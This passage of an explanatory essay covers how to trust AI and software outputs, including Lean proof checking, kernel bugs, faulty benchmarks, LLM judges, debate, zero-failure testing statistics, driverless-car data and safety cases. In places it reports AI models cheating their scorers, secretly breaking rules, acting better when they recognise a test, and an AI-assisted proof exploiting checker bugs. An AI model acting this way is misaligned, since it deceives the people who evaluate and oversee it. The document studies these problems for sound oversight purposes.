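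That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous errors are those that make a statement easier to prove. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code do not state the paper's main theorem in Lean, according to the Xena post, which adds that OpenAI never claimed they did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume, wrongly, that the conjecture itself had been proved in Lean.

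An expert can check the statements of many theorems in a few minutes, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement in Lean relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a careless misstatement of such a precise list would probably be false, and so impossible to prove. The proof would be weaker evidence if the system that wrote the definitions could also adjust them until the proof went through. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation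 effort but warn that a hasty one could do lasting damage.

The kernel also does not check the version of the proof that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The result may still be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who builds on a step in the written proof cannot rely on Lean having checked it.

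Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result applies to a method that must resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical text. It doesn't prevent an expert from confirming that one short statement means what it should.

Finally, a correct and faithful statement may still be less important than people think. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post published after the Lean code came out, argues that the code proves a weak kind of existence, which doesn't qualify under the official description of the prize problem unless the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this, because the dispute is over which theorem the prize requires.

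### Faults in the kernel itself

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the "disproof" exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The bug made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

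A version of a second kernel that was one week out of date also accepted the proof. This kernel had been written independently in another programming language and had a different bug, but the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the second bug. Two kernels with unrelated bugs protect well against accidental errors, because an ordinary faulty proof is unlikely to trigger both bugs, but they protect less well against a producer that can search for a proof that both kernels will accept.

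Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes another fault, this one outside the kernel's logic, in the supporting software that Lean uses to cut up text. Someone exploiting it could make a few meaningless lines appear on screen as a checked proof of Fermat's theorem.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote both one of these kernels and a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. The official kernel checked that proof. The compiler, which translates the new kernel into machine instructions, could still introduce an error, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language with a different compiler. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms,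 the new kernel comes close to a possibly perfect channel, and the remaining doubts belong mostly in $C$.

Such protection matters more as proofs grow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. No person could read the whole proof, so for now accepting it depends on trusting the kernels and on the theorem being stated correctly.

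### Proving software correct

Programmers can use the same kind of proof to show that software meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, unrelated to Lean's, controls access to memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code match a formal specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects, and verification found another 144.

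CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a compiler for the C programming language with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers on millions of randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. The bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After Leroy's team fixed them, Yang's team found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code in six years of processor time.

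This is impressive evidence that proof removes the faults it addresses. The faults that remain tend to be in the assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code were correct. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in common processors that let programs read memory they should not have had access to. seL4 needed a workaround on those processors, although its proof contained no mistake. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. All came from the specifications, the verification tools or the connections to unverified software.

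A specification can also be wrong in a way that no proof would reveal. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software had to block reverse thrust in the air, and the specification treated turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft slid on the wet runway without its wheels turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust, as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end.

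Two well-known papers had argued much earlier that program proofs could not deliver what their supporters promised. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed out that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, explained it to one another and used it elsewhere. Program proofs are long and dull, so nobody would do this for them, and mistakes would go unnoticed.

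The reply is that a kernel can check the dull part of a proof, so people need to examine only the kernel, the rules and the statement. Thousands of people use the same kernel, and Lean's July bug was found and fixed quickly, which looks much like the social process De Millo and colleagues had in mind. Their objection still applies to the thousands of lines of AI-written definitions that nobody has read. They were also right that a successful check does not explain a theorem, which is why mathematicians complain about papers they can't follow even when Lean accepts the proof.

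Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, made a more philosophical objection. A proof is about an abstract program on an abstract machine, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process behaves. Computer scientists reacted angrily, though many of them had never claimed otherwise. A calculation of a bridge's strength holds if the steel behaves as assumed. A program proof is conditional in the same way, and engineers can use it to identify which assumptions to test. Meltdown supports Fetzer's point that such assumptions can be false, but the proof is still useful because the 144 defects would have caused trouble on perfect hardware too.

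### Tests and judges that make mistakes

Most of what AI systems produce has no formal specification, so developers have to use weaker checkers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects, uses tests to check models' solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, even though people had already reviewed the problems. This figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected the hardest problems, but even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would have faulty tests.

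When a checker rejects more right answers, wrong ones make up a larger share of those it accepts. If the checker in the table above still caught 95% of wrong answers but passed only 10% of right ones, the first producer's error rate among accepted answers would rise from 1.4% to 11%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that requires a detail missing from the problem description, so passing such a test may reflect memory rather than skill.

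When nobody can write tests, developers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Kim and colleagues, whose work on shared errors appears in the previous section, used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge. They marked other models' answers right when they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared were marked right. They underrated more accurate models because right answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had made a mistake.

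The accepted-error formula shows how much shared mistakes can raise the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose an assistant answers 20% of multiple-choice questions wrongly. The judge is also wrong on 40% of those questions, and when both are wrong they choose the same answer 60% of the time, the average in one of Kim and colleagues' data sets. The judge then accepts 24% of the wrong answers. If it also accepts 90% of the right ones, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 1.4% for the checker in the table.

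This judge only compared answers. A judge that looks for flaws in a written argument might do better, because checking an argument can be easier than answering the question. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each combination of judge and model against known right answers. The bank could do this with disputes its clerks have already settled.

### Debate

Some answers are too difficult for any available judge to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, each trying to win. For example, one model claims that a 300-page file shows a customer is owed a refund. The other denies this and names the step in the argument it considers false. The first defends that step, and the dispute narrows until it depends on something the judge can read, such as the date on one page.

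The debate proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues supported it with a comparison from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions that have short, checkable evidence, such as a factorisation. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could in principle settle a much larger class of questions, including who will win some board games on very large boards. In practice, debaters are imperfect and judges can be misled.

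Experiments with debate have given mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested it on questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) covered a wider range of tasks. Debate helped judges who lacked the relevant text, but when judges had the same information as the debaters, it was not consistently better than letting them answer alone.

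*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a deeper difficulty with debate, which is that a dishonest debater can sometimes construct a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to a faulty step. A judge who accepts such arguments will let false conclusions through, but one who rejects every argument of that length will also reject sound ones.

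## How much failure-free testing can prove

Some wrong answers will get past the bank's checkers, however good they are, and the bank needs to know how many. Suppose it tests the whole system, checkers included, on 1,000 disputes picked at random from its real traffic and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but a system that fails once in 5,000 disputes would usually get through the same test without a failure.

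If a system fails on each demand with probability $q$, independently of the others, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true probability is below $q$ must run enough tests that a system no better than $q$ would pass them all only one time in twenty:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

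| Claim about the system | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

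The bank's 1,000 disputes therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for 95% confidence from $3/q$ to $4.7/q$, and a second raises it to $6.3/q$. The bank can't avoid the extra tests by fixing the fault and continuing the count. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that testers must start again after any change to the software, unless they can show that the change leaves the earlier results valid.

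The bank could also spoil the test by adjusting the system until it passes. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. To pass, the software had to recognise every one of 60, 600 or 1,500 under-age customers. But the researchers set the age threshold after seeing the results, just high enough to catch all of them, and they acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

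### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 worked out what the rule means for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail once every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

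Developers test a program, fix each fault that appears and test again, but extrapolating from the improvement can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment, in which six repairs cut one program's chance of failing on an input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

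Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 71.

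Voting among several versions does not remove the problem either. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if the actual rate of joint failure is once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, and engineers who assume independence will underestimate that rate about 300-fold.

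Testing is more practical for systems that receive few demands. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a system to the aviation standard in about 16 months if it received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They doubted that many real systems would be so quick to test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster and cheaper computers had since made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the program that judges the results is always right.

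### What a failure-free record predicts

The 95% in the rule means that a bad system would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good. Calculating that chance requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a belief about the system before the test and updates it using the result.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini did this for software that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. They assumed that it fails at some constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and that the observer begins by treating all rates alike. Low rates make a long failure-free run more likely, so after the run the observer's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time $t$ over that belief gives

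$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million.

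Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody really starts out treating all failure rates alike, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe before the test to reach a stronger conclusion. In their example, the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

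Strong prior beliefs need their own evidence, such as the developer's record. If a company has used the same method on $n$ similar products and all of them met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next one will too. After ten successes out of ten, the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, assuming it is similar to the old ones.

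Many later writers thought the 1993 paper set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one in 10,000 or 100,000. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never proposed such a limit, and that it would be absurd to apply the same one to a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system and to air traffic control. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

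### Why people trust airliner software

A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that if 1,000 aircraft each carried one system that only just met this target, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. Yet no one has tested the software in these systems for three billion hours before its first flight.

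Regulators rely first on how the developers worked. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets requirements for planning, testing and documentation, which are stricter where a failure would be more dangerous. Daniels and Tudor report that it also includes a warning that developing software to one of its levels does not establish a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini summarized an earlier edition's position as being that, because nobody can prove the target, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They later recalled that some people had called this a caricature.

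Conservative design is another reason for confidence. Engineers change as little as they can from earlier designs and keep the most dangerous functions simple and separate from the rest. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European aviation regulator does not accept a careful process as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls, and it promotes separately developed programs. Its American counterpart disagrees. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separate programs would help, but by an unknown amount.

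Aircraft in service then accumulate flying hours far faster than any test could. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 30 million hours in a decade. A decade without a catastrophic software failure would support a claim of less than one such failure per ten million hours. That is a hundred times weaker than the target, and the fleet would need a thousand years to log the three billion hours required to support the target itself.

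The good safety record of airliners is evidence that these methods work in combination, but it is much weaker evidence about which of them matter, or about a new kind of system. In their retrospect, Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry had missed the chance to learn which methods matter. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They also reject the argument that regulators were right to stop asking for numbers because no one can demonstrate that a system meets the target. They want the regulator and the public to know when the evidence gives only limited confidence in a new aircraft.

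### How earlier evidence shortens the test

The bank might have good reasons to trust its system before testing it, such as a checker with a machine-checked proof. The British authorities were in a similar position when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the original target for the reactor's main protection software was a PFD of no more than one in 10,000. The experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The authorities eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because they could rely more heavily on the simpler back-up system. Extensive testing after licensing supported that figure.

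During the discussions, some people argued roughly that if they were fairly sure a system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) was below one in 10,000, they could safely treat it as certain to be below one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such reasoning is ever valid. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the PFD is below one in 100,000 and says nothing more. Her statement allows a 1% chance that the system fails on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be about 1%, a thousand times the figure she was confident about.

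This method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the few beliefs that an assessor can defend and then assumes the worst about everything else. It becomes much less pessimistic once testing begins, since a system that always fails would fail the first test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a version in which the assessor begins with confidence $\theta$ that the PFD is no higher than some ambitious figure $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a more modest figure $b$. The worst case places all her doubt just above $b$, where tests are least likely to expose it. After $n$ failure-free tests, her confidence in $b$ is then at least

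$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The next table applies this to the bank, with $b$ at one in 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ at one in 100,000.

| Confidence before the test that the PFD is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free disputes needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

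The simple rule requires 30,000 tests. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about a quarter as many, while a sceptic needs almost twice as many as the rule requires. The saving is justified only if the prior confidence is. By the formula for a developer's record, 90% confidence would require eight earlier systems that all achieved a failure rate of one in 100,000, and confirming that rate for even one of them by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free demands. A proof is a better source of prior confidence, but one is available only for the bank's comparison program, not for the language model.

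### When the tests are not independent

All these figures apply only if the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the next. Suppose the bank's policy database sometimes goes out of date, and the assistant then gets every dispute wrong until somebody notices. Most failures will come in long runs, and testing done while the database is up to date will miss those runs, however many disputes it includes.

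Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent this with a second number, $\lambda$, which here stands for the probability that a failure follows a failure. When $q$ is small, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence becomes roughly

$$\frac{3}{(1-\lambda)\,q}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bank needs 300,000 tests instead of 30,000. If $\lambda$ is 100%, the system passes either every test or none, so tests after the first add no information.

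An assessor rarely knows $\lambda$, and even a slight doubt about independence can matter in a very long test. Suppose she is 99% sure that the system fails independently, on average once in 100,000 demands. Her other hypothesis, at 1%, is that it fails on 1% of demands, all in one unbroken run that a test would almost certainly miss. After 30,000 successes, her confidence in the first hypothesis is still 98.7%. After 300,000 it has dropped to 83%, and after 500,000 to 40%. By then, a system that fit the first hypothesis would probably have failed at least once, so the perfect record begins to suggest that the test is missing failures.

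This example leaves out the possibility that the software contains no faults. Including it would keep her confidence from falling so far. But Salako and Zhao show that, under their assumptions, if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, good results will eventually reduce it, and in some cases a few isolated failures would reassure her more than none, because they are evidence that failures do not come in runs.

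Daniels and Tudor use examples of this kind to argue against software failure rates in general. A program that mishandles 29 February could have started on 1 March 2016 and run without failure for 35,040 hours, then failed the next day. Running a thousand copies would not have helped, because they would all have reached the leap day at the same time. This is a stronger argument against careless sampling than against probability. Users would encounter a leap day every four years, so a test that represented their use would have included one. The bank can reduce the risk by spreading its tests over many months and deliberately including days when the database changed.

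### Driverless cars

Cars are the clearest case in which a developer has accumulated enough use to test a demanding claim. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving such a test would take. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

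No company had a fleet that could do this in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has since published results covering 271.3 million miles in five American cities up to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Those reductions amount to 841 and 55 crashes respectively, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

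These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three of the more serious crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Even a fleet whose true average was nine would record three or fewer only about one time in fifty, so if the figure for human drivers is right, luck cannot explain the difference.

Waymo calculated the human figure itself, from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates. People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo applied a correction of 32%. Without it, injury crashes would still be down by roughly three-quarters. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people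 would normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Companies must report every contact, however slight, so the IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes to include in that comparison. They judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes serious enough to count, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

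Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes several other objections from critics. Waymo's new cars have expensive sensors, and the comparison group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This matters when choosing between a Waymo and a new car with good brakes, but not when asking whether the taxis make the city's streets safer than they are now. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such totals can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual failures and minor incidents.

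Waymo's mileage is also still too low to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The total is almost exactly their 275 million miles, but Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so the zero-failure rule does not apply, regardless of who was at fault. At the 2016 national rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, and a fleet half as dangerous would have three or more almost as often. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately. Its cars added about 50 million miles in three months in the spring of 2026, and at that pace they would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

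The national rate is also an imperfect standard, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's results come from city streets. Waymo has also changed its software over the years, so the record covers a series of versions rather than the current one alone. On an older copy of its safety page, Waymo calls the mileage "retrospective validation" and says it uses other methods to decide whether its system is ready. People who ride in a new version therefore trust it for much the same reasons that airline passengers trust a new aircraft.

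### Testing a general assistant

A general assistant is harder to test than a taxi because it has many tasks and its failures are harder to recognise than an injury. As the example of the two banks showed, the same system can have very different failure rates on different mixes of demands. Testers who know the real mix can weight their results to match it, as Wiesbrock explains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

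Nobody knows the real mix of demands on a general assistant, and it changes as people find new uses for the assistant. Some users also look for failures on purpose. Suppose the bank has shown that its assistant wrongly refunds fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary customers. A fraudster who finds wording that always gets a refund can use it every day and share it with others. The bank's test was sound, but its result no longer applies because the mix of demands has changed.

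A new version of an assistant is easier to retest than a new version of a car, because the bank can keep its 30,000 disputes and run them through the new model overnight. The results count as new evidence only if nobody has used those disputes to train or adjust the model. The disputes also test only the reply to the first message well, since what a customer writes next depends on that reply. The bank therefore still needs some fresh conversations with each version, and it may never complete 30,000 of them if the supplier replaces the model every few months.

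The result also depends on how accurately a reviewer judges each answer. If the reviewer misses half of all failures, the bank needs 60,000 apparently failure-free disputes to support the claim that 30,000 would otherwise support. If the reviewer marks one correct answer in 1,000 as wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 disputes. The bank will then have to recheck each apparent failure, and it will be tempted to dismiss any real failures as reviewer errors too. Faulty benchmark tests cause the same problem on a larger scale.

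An assistant can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. The bank would face a similar choice if its assistant marked disputes as resolved without settling them. It should count these as failures, but its reviewers can find them only by looking beyond the assistant's own record.

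### Systems that recognise a test

A reactor protection system responds in the same way to a real emergency and to an exact imitation of one, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published tests of whether models would secretly break rules, for example by hiding information from their users. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they broke the rules less often when they did. To check whether this recognition caused the better behaviour, the researchers strengthened it in some runs, which reduced rule-breaking, and weakened it in others, which increased rule-breaking. Training against secret rule-breaking greatly reduced it but also made the models more likely to mention being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary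 use.

Developers have since reported similar recognition of tests in newer models. In some cases they found signs of it in a model's internal activity when its written reasoning did not mention a test, so searching the reasoning for such remarks can miss it.

The zero-failure rule can support a much weaker claim when a system recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of the bank's test disputes and handles those with special care. Only the other 3,000 of its 30,000 successes are evidence about ordinary use, and they support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If the assistant recognises every test, the results show only how it behaves when tested. The bank cannot correct for this without knowing how many tests the assistant recognised.

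More realistic tests help, though a model that is better at its work may also be better at detecting small differences between a test and real use. The surest remedy is for the bank to have clerks examine a sample of the disputes that the assistant has already settled for real customers. The assistant can't distinguish these disputes from the rest unless it can tell which ones the clerks will pick. But the bank then learns of each failure only after it has harmed a customer, so it can use this method only where it can tolerate the failures.

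## Safety cases, and the chance that the argument itself is wrong

The bank now has a proof about its comparison program, a run of failure-free tests, and clerks' reviews of some of the disputes that the assistant has settled. To decide whether the assistant may work alone, someone has to combine this evidence into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents kill people. British law has required offshore oil operators to write safety cases since the early 1990s, following a 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform.

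### A small safety case

Suppose the bank wants the assistant to settle disputes over charges of up to £200 without a clerk. The main claim of the safety case is that, over the next six months, refunds the bank doesn't owe will cost it less than 20p per dispute on average. Four sub-claims support this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No refund that passes the comparison program exceeds the original charge | A machine-checked proof about the program | The program compares amounts in different currencies, and the specification overlooked this |
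| Every refund passes through that program | The payment system takes instructions from no other program, and security testers found no way round it | An old administrator account still works |
| The assistant approves a refund that isn't owed in fewer than 1 dispute in 1,000 | 3,000 randomly chosen disputes without such an error | The clerks who judged the results missed some errors |
| The next six months will resemble the test | The bank has fixed the model version and sends unfamiliar kinds of dispute to clerks | Fraudsters discover wording that gets a refund |

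The proof and the design of the payment system limit each wrong refund to £200. The tests, together with the steps that keep conditions the same, limit wrong refunds to fewer than one dispute in 1,000. The average loss per dispute is therefore below £200 divided by 1,000, or 20p.

No single piece of evidence could support the claim. The proof would be worthless if the assistant could pay customers by another route, and it cannot show whether a refund is owed. The tests would probably miss an error that happens once in 100,000 disputes. If that error were a refund of £1 million, it would cost the bank £10 per dispute on average, fifty times the limit. Ruling out such an error by testing alone would take hundreds of thousands of disputes, whereas the proof and the payment system's design rule it out directly.

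Setting out the argument this way lets a critic attack a particular line and makes gaps easier to see. For example, nothing in the table concerns customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses, so the bank could not use this case to tell them that the assistant treats them fairly.

A safety case has the same weakness as a long task, because every sub-claim must be true. If the bank is 95% sure of each of its four sub-claims, and its doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. With 50 sub-claims, each 99% certain, it is about 61%. The bank may also have made a mistake in the reasoning that joins the sub-claims, and more evidence for each of them would not correct it.

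### How doubt about the argument changes the figure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader needs the overall chance, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. Applied to the failure of a system, their formula is

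$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{failure}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

Suppose the claimed chance of failure is one in a billion, but the argument for that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. If the system did fail, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

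| Claimed chance of failure | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of failure if it is flawed | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 990 |

Making the argument ten times less likely to be flawed makes failure ten times less likely, while making the claimed figure a thousand times smaller has almost no effect. The bank's claim of 1 in 1,000 is modest enough that a small doubt about the argument barely changes it, but a one in ten chance of a flaw would roughly double the overall figure.

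In the cautious calculation from the previous section, Bishop and colleagues set the probability of failure to 1 if the assessor was wrong. Ord and colleagues allow a lower value, but the assessor has to defend it, and they consider this probability the hardest of the numbers to estimate.

### How often arguments are flawed

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers don't meet the conditions for retraction, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher, though it may differ between fields.

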